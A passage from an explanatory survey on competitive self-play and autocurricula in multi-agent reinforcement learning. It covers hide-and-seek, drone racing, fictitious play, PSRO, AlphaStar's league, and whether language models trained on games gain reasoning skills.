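The results depended on what counted as a new situation. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, the agent travelled widely and moved the boxes a lot. When the boxes' rotation and speed also counted, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, probably because an agent with so many quantities to vary can find novelty without touching a box. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting when both used the full observations, but still did worse than counting box positions alone.

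Baker and colleagues conclude that curiosity needs a person to specify which features of the world are interesting, whereas competition does not. This seems broadly right, though movement is a crude measure of skill, and a curious agent given the right hint did learn to move boxes by itself. Competition also depended on the designers' choices. Changing the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of one for the team, could greatly increase the training needed.

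### The transfer tests

If the agents had accumulated skills, those skills should help with other tasks. Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tests in the same simulated world. They compared agents trained first on hide-and-seek with agents trained first by counting visits and agents that started from scratch.

| Test | Task | Agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
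| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final level as agents starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

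Hide-and-seek gave agents a small advantage on three of the five tests. It did not help them in the shelter construction test, where they had to learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of games.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents taken from each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose steadily, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. In object counting, first-stage agents did extremely well, but agents lost the ability in later stages. On the two construction tests, the stage made little difference, and agents that had never used a tool did about as well as experienced builders.

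Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents reused ways of representing the world, such as keeping track of where things are, but could not separate a skill like building from the game in which they learned it. So the fourth step of the argument holds within the game, where each strategy built on earlier ones, but there is much less evidence that the agents accumulated generally useful skills.

### Wrestling and soccer

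Two other studies from the same period used simpler worlds. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated human-shaped and four-legged bodies to play one-on-one games. In sumo wrestling, an agent won by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. The winner received a reward of +1,000 and the loser −1,000, and both received −1,000 for a draw. The agents learned moves that were not specifically rewarded. In sumo, they learned a stable fighting stance, and in one run an agent stepped aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker learned to feint.

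The agents could not start from the result of the match alone, because a body that cannot stand will almost never win by chance. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a reward for basic movement and gradually replaced it with the reward for winning. At each step t the agent received

rₜ = αₜ sₜ + (1 − αₜ) R

where sₜ is the movement reward and R is the result of the match, which counts only at the last step. The weight αₜ falls from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10 to 15% of training. Other agents kept the movement reward throughout, and they lost clearly to the agents that had moved on to winning. The sumo wrestlers among them had merely learned to stand and to move towards the centre of the ring. Competition therefore took over only once a designed reward had taught the agents to stand and walk.

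Opponents evidently need to be varied as well as equal in strength. Bansal and colleagues trained four human-shaped wrestlers against different selections of past opponents and then matched them against one another. The one that had always faced the latest version won only 25% of its matches on average, while the one that had faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Their claim that self-play provides a perfect curriculum, because an opponent of equal strength is always the right level of difficulty, is therefore too simple.

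Wrestling taught the agents balance that was useful in another task. In a simulated wind that it had never met in training, a wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while an agent trained alone to walk lasted 179. In the strongest wind, the figures were 123 and 95. The test shows that an opponent can teach balance, but wrestlers are shoved during training and the walker was not, so an agent trained alone with random pushes might have learned it as well.

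In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition between simulated soccer teams would produce cooperation within them. They trained a population of 32 agents in two-against-two matches, with teammates and opponents drawn at random. The agents received rewards for goals and two simpler rewards, one for running towards the ball and one for moving it towards the opposing goal. From time to time, a weak agent copied a stronger one, including the weight it gave to each reward, with small random changes, so match results determined how much the simpler rewards counted.

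At first the agents all chased the ball. Later the reward for running towards it became less important, teammates spread out, and long passes became more common, until they were as frequent as long interceptions. Liu and colleagues then set up a situation that clearly favoured passing, with two opponents blocking the way and a teammate free on one side. After 5 billion steps of training, an agent's team completed 0 or 31 passes in 100 trials, depending on which side the teammate was on. After 80 billion steps, it completed 76 or 56.

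The players learned to work together, and pressure from rivals appears to have been part of the reason. But soccer teammates both gain when their team scores, and hide-and-seek teammates receive identical rewards, so agents in these games have no incentive to profit at their own team's expense. The games therefore don't test the other half of the theory, that conflicts within a group create new challenges. As evidence for that half, Leibo and colleagues could cite only early simulations in which some agents learned to punish others for overusing a shared resource.

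### Rivals and designed training

These older studies show what competition can produce, but not that it works better than a well-designed training programme. Designed training has also improved. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes methods that generate many versions of a task and select those the agent seems likely to learn most from. A fair comparison would keep the computing budget fixed and change only whether the agent has an adaptive opponent. Studies since 2025 have come closer to such a comparison, with mixed results.

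The most favourable evidence comes from drone racing. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones in four ways in the same simulator. Some drones trained alone and others against an opponent that was also learning. In each case, some received a conventional reward for any progress towards the next gate, and others received a sparser reward for passing gates and completing laps, which was larger if they did so first.

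Drones trained with the sparse reward against an opponent won 91% of their simulated races against the other three types. Their advantage was clearest on tracks with obstacles, where a drone had to move away from the next gate before it could reach it. A drone trained alone with the progress reward failed every run on these tracks because the detour reduced its reward. A drone trained alone with the sparse reward succeeded in 98% of its runs on the simpler obstacle track but none on the harder one. Since this drone differed from the winning type only in having no opponent, its failure on the harder track is good evidence that competition led the agents to find behaviours they would otherwise have missed.

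However, races between two drones naturally favour one that has trained with an opponent, and a drone flying alone is always first, so its reward puts little pressure on it to fly fast. Competition also did not make up for a poor reward. Drones that trained against an opponent, using the progress reward plus a bonus for overtaking, often did worse than drones that trained alone with the progress reward. In races between real drones, the best policy won none of its three races against an erratic opponent of a kind it had not met in training. It crashed in all three, twice while clearly ahead.

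Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, made a more direct comparison between two ways of training a language model to write legal arguments. In one version, an earlier copy of the model attacked each argument, and the model earned extra reward if the argument survived. The other version used the same curriculum and a comparable amount of computing, but had no attacker or extra reward. A separate model then judged pairs of arguments without knowing which version had produced them. The competitive version won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. With a stronger attacker, each version won 32.

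The samples are small, and an early advantage of 29% on 18 cases disappeared when Kim added 11 more. The reward was also faulty, because it depended on whether the attacker cited the same authorities as a model answer, but a good attacker cites the law that favours the other side. The attacks therefore had almost no effect on the reward, so the model had little reason to adapt to them. The result is evidence that adding an opponent does not automatically create an autocurriculum, and weaker evidence that a working autocurriculum would not have helped.

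Other studies compare an opponent that learns with one that does not. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for 320,000 games of a four-player card game. An agent trained against its current self won 43.5% of games against three copies of a rule-based player, where an even share would be 25%. An agent trained only against that same rule-based player won 37.8%. This is surprising because the second agent had practised against the test opponent. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent exposes the learner to too few situations. However, the self-play agent also gained more experience from the same number of games, because it played all four seats and learned from each, while the other agent learned from one. Each result comes from a single training run.

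Language models show a similar pattern. In *MARSHAL* (2025), models trained against fixed expert opponents did worse on unfamiliar games than models trained by self-play. But self-play can also narrow an agent's experience. *PillagerBench* (2025) had a team of language-model agents play 20 games in a row against a copy of itself in each of two Minecraft contests. In one contest, the team's average result against other opponents improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 points behind after 15 games. In the other, where the opponent's strategy mattered more, its average fell from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games.

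Researchers often combine the two approaches. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains simulated drivers by self-play while an algorithm selects the traffic scenarios that seem most useful for learning. *KlaskTron* (2026), which trains agents for a physical table game, found that rewarding only goals produced passive players. The best players came from self-play with an extra, gradually withdrawn reward for moving the ball towards the goal. Bansal and colleagues had used much the same solution nine years earlier.

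*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained model, which had already learned from its training data what a ramp is for. One hider and one seeker played rounds of five games. After each round, they reviewed what had happened and added written lessons to a file for the next. Hiders built shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers used ramps to climb over walls by round 10 (about 50 games). The 2019 agents needed about 25 million and 100 million games, but they started with no knowledge, and *AgentGarten* warns against reading the figures as a ratio of efficiency. It is also unclear how much the opponent contributed, because an agent working alone with a simulated loader in a quarry used the same method of written lessons and raised its score from 30 to 91 out of 100 in four rounds.

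## When competing agents cycle instead of improving

Agents that set one another new tasks accumulate skill only if their new behaviour still works against old opponents, and often it doesn't. An agent can beat its latest opponent and lose to an earlier one, so training can cycle even though every step looks like an improvement.

### Rock, paper, scissors by hand

Suppose a learner trains by self-play, and each new version is the best reply to the version before it. If version 1 plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock. Each new version always beats the one before it, but version 4 is identical to version 1, and more training only repeats the cycle.

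In fictitious play, each version is the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. The learner adds up what each move would have earned against every earlier version, counting 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and picks the move with the highest total. If its current move ties for the highest total, it keeps that move.

| Version | Earlier rocks, papers, scissors | Total for rock | Total for paper | Total for scissors | Choice |
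|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| 5 | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 3, 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Scissors |
| 11 | 1, 3, 6 | 3 | −5 | 2 | Rock |

The learner plays rock once, then paper three times, scissors six times and rock nine times, with each later run three versions longer than the one before. The history grows faster than the runs, so each run shifts the average less. After 64 versions, the shares are 44% rock, 23% paper and 33% scissors. After 6,634 versions, each share is within about one percentage point of a third.

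In fictitious play, only the average of an agent's versions approaches the equilibrium. The latest version still plays a single move and is as easy to beat as before. To benefit from the method, one has to keep the old versions and draw one at random for each game, or train a network to imitate their average.

### Transitive and non-transitive strength

Strength is transitive if an agent that beats B also beats everyone B beats. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a stricter definition. In a transitive game, every agent v has a rating f(v), and the result of a match is the difference between two ratings:

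φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a transitive game, each agent's rating determines how well it does against every opponent, so an agent that improves against one improves against all. In a cyclic game, each agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in a broad class of symmetric zero-sum games is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

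Self-play relies on the transitive part. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, such as chess and Go. In games with hidden information, such as poker, it can cycle and produce policies that are easy to exploit.

Forgetting makes cycling worse, because a network that stops training against a strategy can lose its ability to beat it, even if the game is transitive. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how this happens in StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies, and each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. Some strategies take longer to master, so a learner drops them for ones that start winning sooner. The neglected strategies then look even weaker, because no agent in training plays them well.

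### What rewards and ratings hide

In a zero-sum game, reward against another learner is a poor measure of progress. Two equal agents each win half their games whether they are both improving, standing still or going in circles. When Pasumarti and colleagues trained two racing drones against each other, the higher reward alternated between them. The win rate against the previous version is no better, since an agent that cycles from rock to paper to scissors beats its previous version every time.

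The usual alternative is an Elo rating, a single number for each player, originally devised for chess. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(A) − f(B))))

where α sets the scale. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, they all receive the same rating, and the formula predicts even odds for matches whose outcome is certain. If paper then meets rock more often than scissors, its rating rises although its play is unchanged. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that this is a general problem: when strength is non-transitive, long-run ratings depend on who plays whom. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) traces the wrong predictions to the cyclic part of the game, which Elo averages away, and gives each player several extra numbers to represent it.

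A rating can also misrank agents. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), agent C usually beats both A and B, while A beats only B, yet A and C receive the same rating.

### Playing against the past

The simplest remedy is to include past versions among the opponents, as OpenAI did for Dota 2. This requires some storage and some games against weak players, and it guarantees nothing by itself. With fictitious play, the average of the versions is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But convergence can be slow, since even a game with three moves needed thousands of versions, and much of the training goes into beating opponents that are no longer competitive.

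In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues compared training methods for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent. In a simplified setup with one map and a fixed training budget, self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519 and fictitious play reached 1,143. The best method, at 1,540, mixed self-play with games against the past versions that beat the agent most often.

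Self-play's rating was nearly as good as the best method's, but the rating didn't show that self-play agents had forgotten how to beat some of their past versions. Vinyals and colleagues also recorded each agent's win rate against the past version that beat it most often. This averaged 46% for self-play, and between 69% and 71% for the methods that used past versions.

### Policy-space response oracles

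Past versions need not all count equally. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which calculates how much each should count. It works as follows:

1. Start with a small pool of policies for each player.
2. Play the policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
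3. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute a mixture of policies for each player, such as a Nash equilibrium of that game.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from this mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2.

The opponents' policies stay fixed during step 4, so each new learner faces a stationary problem. Several older methods differ only in how they weight the policies in step 3. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the endless cycle, and equal weights give fictitious play.

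When step 3 uses the Nash equilibrium, rock-paper-scissors takes two rounds of training. The pool starts with rock, and the best reply is paper, which joins the pool. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is now to play only paper, and the best reply is scissors. Once all three are in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no reply can do better than break even on average.

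If the replies are exact, this version always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. In the worst case, it must first add every possible strategy to the pool, as it just did, which is feasible with three moves but not in StarCraft. In practice, reinforcement learning produces the replies, so they are only approximate.

PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Every new policy needs its own training run, which may have to relearn the basics, and with K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries. With ten policies each, two players need 100 entries and four need 10,000. Lanctot and colleagues built a parallel version that avoids the table but loses some accuracy. Researchers are still trying to reduce these demands. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) proposes removing game simulation, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best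 Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience required.

The extra variety clearly helped in a game of laser tag. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of independent learners, then matched agents from separate but otherwise identical training runs. Depending on the map, the combined score of these new pairs was 34% to 72% lower than that of pairs that had trained together. With the parallel version of PSRO, the drop was 5.5% to 15%. In a small poker game, PSRO ended further from equilibrium than a neural-network form of fictitious play, but won more against fixed, weaker opponents.

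An equilibrium strategy protects a player from exploitation but may not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Some recent work therefore trains agents to do both. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) learned by playing against a league of strong agents, its own past versions, and deliberately flawed players, such as ones that were too aggressive or too cautious.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested PSRO on two highly cyclic games, including Colonel Blotto, in which players divide coins among several areas and try to win the most areas. Training new agents against the Nash mixture worked about as well as training them against all past agents equally, and both methods did much better than the last agent from self-play. The best method trained each agent in the equilibrium only against those it beat or tied with. Training agents against opponents that beat them makes the agents more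 alike, as when rock trains against paper and becomes more like scissors.

Surprisingly, self-play slightly outperformed the Nash and equal-weight methods on Blotto when Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents it produced instead of only the last. So some of self-play's weakness comes from discarding old agents.

### League training

DeepMind found that even fictitious play did not produce strong StarCraft agents. AlphaStar instead trained in a league, where some agents had the job of exposing others' flaws. There were three types:

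- **Main agents** trained against themselves and all past players in the league, meeting the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
- **Main exploiters** trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** trained against all past players, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The league regularly saved copies of all the agents and added them as new players. It also periodically reset the exploiters to their starting point, a network trained to imitate human games. An exploiter could therefore specialise in a trick that would fail against most opponents, and the main agents still had to learn to stop it.

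In the simplified setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. In the full league, the Nash equilibrium over all players gave little weight to old ones. This is good evidence that training was not cycling, although league training has no general convergence guarantee. The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players, but their human opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games therefore do not measure how well people could exploit the agents by playing them repeatedly.

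Besides competition, the agent also relied heavily on human data. Imitating human games was enough to put it above 84% of players. In the simplified setup, an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149.

The full league had twelve agents, each training on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and produced almost 900 players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft agent trained with fewer resources, reports that a single training period for its exploiters would take more than ten days. Shortening the period left the exploiters too weak to keep up with the main agent, so they were of little use to it.

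### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy have a common shape. If strategies are arranged by strength, with the strongest at the top, the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top, because there are few ways to play brilliantly or to lose to everyone, but a vast number of ways to be mediocre.

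"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that these cycles can be enormous. If each player can send n bits of information through its moves while either side can still win, the game contains a cycle of at least 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down). In the proof, players identify themselves through their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. No sensible person would play these strategies, but they show how many ways a learner could cycle without improving.

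Suppose strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A learner keeps a pool of fixed size and admits only strategies that beat every member. If the pool contains only rock, paper qualifies without being stronger overall. If it contains rock, paper and scissors, a strategy that beats all three must come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that progress is certain once the pool is as large as the largest layer the learner has yet to pass.

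The account therefore predicts that weak agents need many different opponents and strong agents need fewer. A good start, from human games or built-in search, should also reduce the number of different opponents an agent needs, because it places the agent above the widest part. In a purely transitive game, one opponent is enough, so self-play works.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine games, sampling roughly a thousand strategies for most of them. Most of the strategies came from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. The expected shape appeared in all nine games. In a simple learning experiment, small pools cycled, but pools above a critical size almost always reached the best strategy. In an artificial, purely cyclic game, no pool size helped. Blotto was also an exception, because stronger play there requires mixing more and more strategies.

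The samples are a tiny fraction of the possible strategies, since even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct ones, and search programs may not resemble the policies a neural network passes through during training. No one can measure the widest layer of a large game in advance. The account explains why diversity helps and why the need for it should fall, but designers can't use it to determine how many opponents to include.

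### Quadrotor racing

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues applied league training to small four-rotor racing drones. One learner raced against three opponents in simulation. In 75% of cases the opponents came from the learner's own past versions, with recent versions more likely to be chosen. Otherwise they came from 20 fixed policies, of which four had trained alone and sixteen came from a group of four drones that had learned together. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, these 20 policies did not adapt to the learner. Training took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train the fixed opponents.

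In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drones trained in the league averaged 4.96 seconds per lap. Drones trained alone were slightly faster, at 4.93 seconds, and came first most often, but they crashed in most of their races. The league drones finished more often than drones trained any other way.

Geles and colleagues also raced each policy against copies of itself, in groups of up to eight. Averaged over all group sizes, the crash rate was 23.30% for league training and 77.99% for solo training. The drones trained alone could not observe their opponents, which makes this comparison less informative. Because their policies were identical, they all chose the same line, and in four-drone races they collided at the first gate 85% of the time.

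The drones that had learned together in groups of four make a fairer comparison, since they could see one another. They had settled into complementary racing lines and almost never collided with their training partners. But against copies of themselves, they completed only about 60% of the course on average. Drones trained against past versions, with or without the fixed league, completed about 90%. The fixed league helped in larger groups, although drones trained with it still completed only 56% of the course in races of eight, twice the number used in training.

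The 64,000 races were a less strict test against unfamiliar opponents, because they included solo-trained and jointly trained drones, and the league drone had practiced against both types. Real races against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, were a stronger test because the drones had never raced against him in training. In five one-on-one races, the league drone completed the full course every time, while Schaepper completed 53% of it on average. In four races against three drones, the drones averaged 92% and he averaged 58%. He finished ahead of a drone in only one race, after two of them had collided with each other.

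Schaepper's best solo flying lap took 5.19 seconds against the drone's 5.10, so raw speed does not explain the gap. He said that falling behind early forced him to take more risks. But the results come from one pilot in nine races, and he flew by onboard video while a motion-capture system gave the drones every racer's position and speed. He never raced a drone that had trained alone, so these results cannot show how much the league contributed.

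The study gives good evidence that drones learn to share a track with unfamiliar opponents by training against varied ones, much as varied partners can help agents learn to cooperate. It gives no evidence that the drones learned to fly faster by interacting. They first learned the course with opponents they could neither see nor hit, and they learned mainly from a direct reward for progress towards the next gate. Their caution also came partly from the reward, not only from competition. The reward penalised collisions and flying too close to others, and increasing the second penalty made the drones safer and slower. The obstacle races run by Pasumarti and colleagues are better evidence that rivalry can improve flying itself.

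## Whether skills learned in games carry over to other tasks

Ratings and race results measure how well an agent plays the game it trained on, but that skill may not help it with other tasks. The hide-and-seek agents gained little on related tasks, even on building a shelter. Skills are more likely to carry over in language models, because these models write out their reasoning both when they play games and when they answer mathematics questions. Several studies since 2025 report that models trained by playing text games against themselves also score higher on tests of mathematics, science and logic, but much of this rise could have come from other kinds of training.

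### One model in both seats

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three two-player games. One was tic-tac-toe. Another was Kuhn poker, which has a deck of three cards, and each player bets on holding the higher one. In the third, the players traded resources that each valued differently. Training repeats four steps:

1. The same model plays both seats. The prompt tells it which seat it is in, and on each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move.
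2. When the game ends, the winning seat receives a reward R of +1 and the losing seat −1. A draw gives both 0.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline b from each seat's reward. The baseline is a running average of what that seat has earned in that game, and the difference is the advantage A.
4. The program uses A to update the model, as in actor-critic training, with the same A for all of a seat's responses in the game.

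In symbols, step 3 is

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

Each seat needs its own baseline because one seat usually has an advantage. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. The first seat's baseline settles near 0.2 and the second seat's near −0.2, so a win counts 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. With a single baseline of 0 for both, the update would on balance reinforce whatever the first player did, whether or not it was good play. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate baselines, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

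A single model cannot simply maximise its average reward over both seats. Let u(x, y) be the first seat's average reward when policy x plays first and policy y plays second. The second seat's average reward is then −u(x, y). If the same policy θ plays both seats, the average over the two is

½ [u(θ, θ) − u(θ, θ)] = 0

for every θ. A perfect player and a hopeless one both score zero, so there is nothing to improve. Self-play instead treats each seat in turn as the learner and holds the other fixed. The program estimates how u(x, θ) changes with x and how −u(θ, y) changes with y, then adds the two changes. A better opening raises the first quantity and a better defence raises the second, and one model can learn both.

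### Gains on reasoning benchmarks

The main test used Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues scored it on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many subjects. Its average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5 after 400 training steps. Three runs with different random seeds gave the same mean, with a margin of 0.5.

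For comparison, they trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

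Self-play beat imitation every time, and giving Qwen3-4B-Base roughly twice as many games to imitate did not help. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, but the other two, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2.0 and 1.4.

This pattern suggests that self-play mostly teaches a base model things that other training also teaches, such as how to work through a question and answer in the required form. Two other results also suggest this. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for each right answer and no opponent, raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 46.0, slightly above self-play, and adding self-play afterwards raised it to about 48. In six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% on average, the self-play model 59.5%, and an instruction-tuned model without self-play training 57.6%.

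It is still remarkable that training on three simple games improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics problems did. To look for an explanation, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Both habits occur in both settings, but this does not establish that the model carried them from one to the other, since training on mathematics could encourage the same habits.

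### Tricks that win games

A reward for winning reinforces everything the winner wrote. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that this includes rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are useless outside the game, as well as general methods such as listing the cases and comparing their expected values. They had GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games and changed the advantage to

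A′ = φA + 0.2ψ

where φ, from 0 to 1, measures how well the reasoning would apply elsewhere, and ψ, from −1 to 1, measures whether it deepens and stays coherent during the game. If A is 0.8, a win through a mere trick, with φ and ψ both 0, earns nothing. A win through general reasoning that develops well, with both equal to 1, earns 1.0.

Oddly, if A is −1.2, the formula gives no penalty for losing through a trick but a penalty of 1.0 for losing with the best general reasoning. The method therefore discourages general reasoning whenever it loses, though over many games good reasoning should win more often than it loses.

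Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's published code in their own setup, again on Qwen3-4B-Base. Averaged over the same eight benchmarks, the untrained model scored 33.1, SPIRAL 37.5 and STRATAGEM 43.3. SPIRAL's ordinary self-play therefore gained 4.4 points, less than half its original gain of 10.5. One possible reason is that Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours of training, while the original SPIRAL runs took about 200 on faster chips.

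Some of the tests are also very small. STRATAGEM raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 10% to 20%, but the contest has 30 problems, so this is only three more correct answers. Part of its advantage presumably came from GPT-4's judgement rather than from play. Ordinary self-play still made the reasoning less tied to the game. Five people rated the reasoning for generality on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. They gave the base model 2.5, SPIRAL 3.2 and STRATAGEM 4.1.

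Skills from games may carry over better to tasks that also involve other agents. *MARSHAL* trained Qwen3-4B, which could already reason, on two competitive games and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. When the model answered questions alone, its average over seven benchmarks rose from 60.7 to 62.8, although its score on graduate-level science fell from 39.4 to 34.9. When copies of the model debated their answers, the average rose from 72.5 to 76.0, and when they worked together, it rose from 79.1 to 82.2.

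The model trained only on Hanabi did well in the cooperative system, but a model trained only on poker did equally well, so the benefit probably didn't come from a specifically cooperative skill. It may have come from paying closer attention to what the other copies wrote, since ignoring their input was one of the failures that training reduced most.

### Separating the teacher, the games and self-play

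*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative breakdown. The researchers suspected that SPIRAL's three games were too few, so they had GPT-5 invent more. GPT-5 wrote each game inside a fixed template that handled the rewards and hidden information, and a second model wrote its own version from the same rules. If the two versions ever produced different outcomes, the researchers discarded the game. This left 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three gave 336 variants.

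Qwen3-32B first played the games against itself, and a smaller model learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained by self-play. Li and colleagues also had models imitate Qwen3-32B on SPIRAL's three games alone, and on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The imitation datasets were all the same length in tokens. The scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

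| Starting model | Before | Imitation, ordinary problems | Imitation, three games | Imitation, all games | Self-play after imitating all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the total gain is 19.4 points. Imitating the teacher on ordinary problems, without games, adds 15.3 points (79%). Switching the imitation data to games adds 1.7 (9%), and self-play adds the last 2.4 (12%). These shares depend on the order of training. SPIRAL's results show that self-play can raise a base model's scores substantially without a teacher, so some of the 15.3 points could probably be gained by either method. The breakdown shows that self-play adds rather little once a model has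 learned to reason from a stronger one.

The teacher's reasoning mattered much more than its moves. When Li and colleagues kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8, well below the untrained model's, because the student learned to answer without thinking first. For the same reason, this control cannot show how much a model gains from learning the answer format alone.

The games' contribution was small, but the ordinary problems were a demanding comparison. About 43% of them were competition mathematics, and Li and colleagues kept only correct solutions. Yet the student that imitated games scored 45.7 in mathematics, against 40.6 for the one that imitated ordinary problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the new card and trading games helped because scoring them takes a lot of arithmetic. On Mistral, the transfer largely failed. Ordinary problems beat the new games by 5.8 points, and imitation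 plus self-play on SPIRAL's three games ended at 42.9, slightly below the untrained model.

The gain from self-play also depended on the baseline. With hundreds of variants, the model met each one too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable. Li and colleagues therefore used

b = (Kȳ + κm) / (K + κ)

Here ȳ is the average reward from K other recent plays of the same game and seat, m is a prediction from the game's rules and size based on all earlier games, and κ sets the weight of the prediction. With κ = 4 and usually four other plays, the average and the prediction usually counted equally. If the other plays averaged 0.5 and the prediction was 0.1, the baseline would be 0.3. With SPIRAL's separate averages, the same games and the same learning opponent raised the score only from 62.5 to 62.7.

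Li and colleagues scored the imitation models at the end of training but selected a checkpoint for each self-play model, which tends to favour self-play. This could easily explain the gain of 0.3 on GLM. The gain on Qwen3-4B-Base looks real, since the model stayed above its starting score throughout, and in a variant of the experiment it was still 2.5 points ahead at the end. Self-play runs took far more compute, averaging about 760 GPU-hours against 23 for imitation runs. Self-play added little even in the games themselves. Against an instruction-tuned model on unfamiliar variants, the self-play model won 42.5% of its best-of-three series and the imitation model won 39.7%.

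### Gains from meaningless rewards

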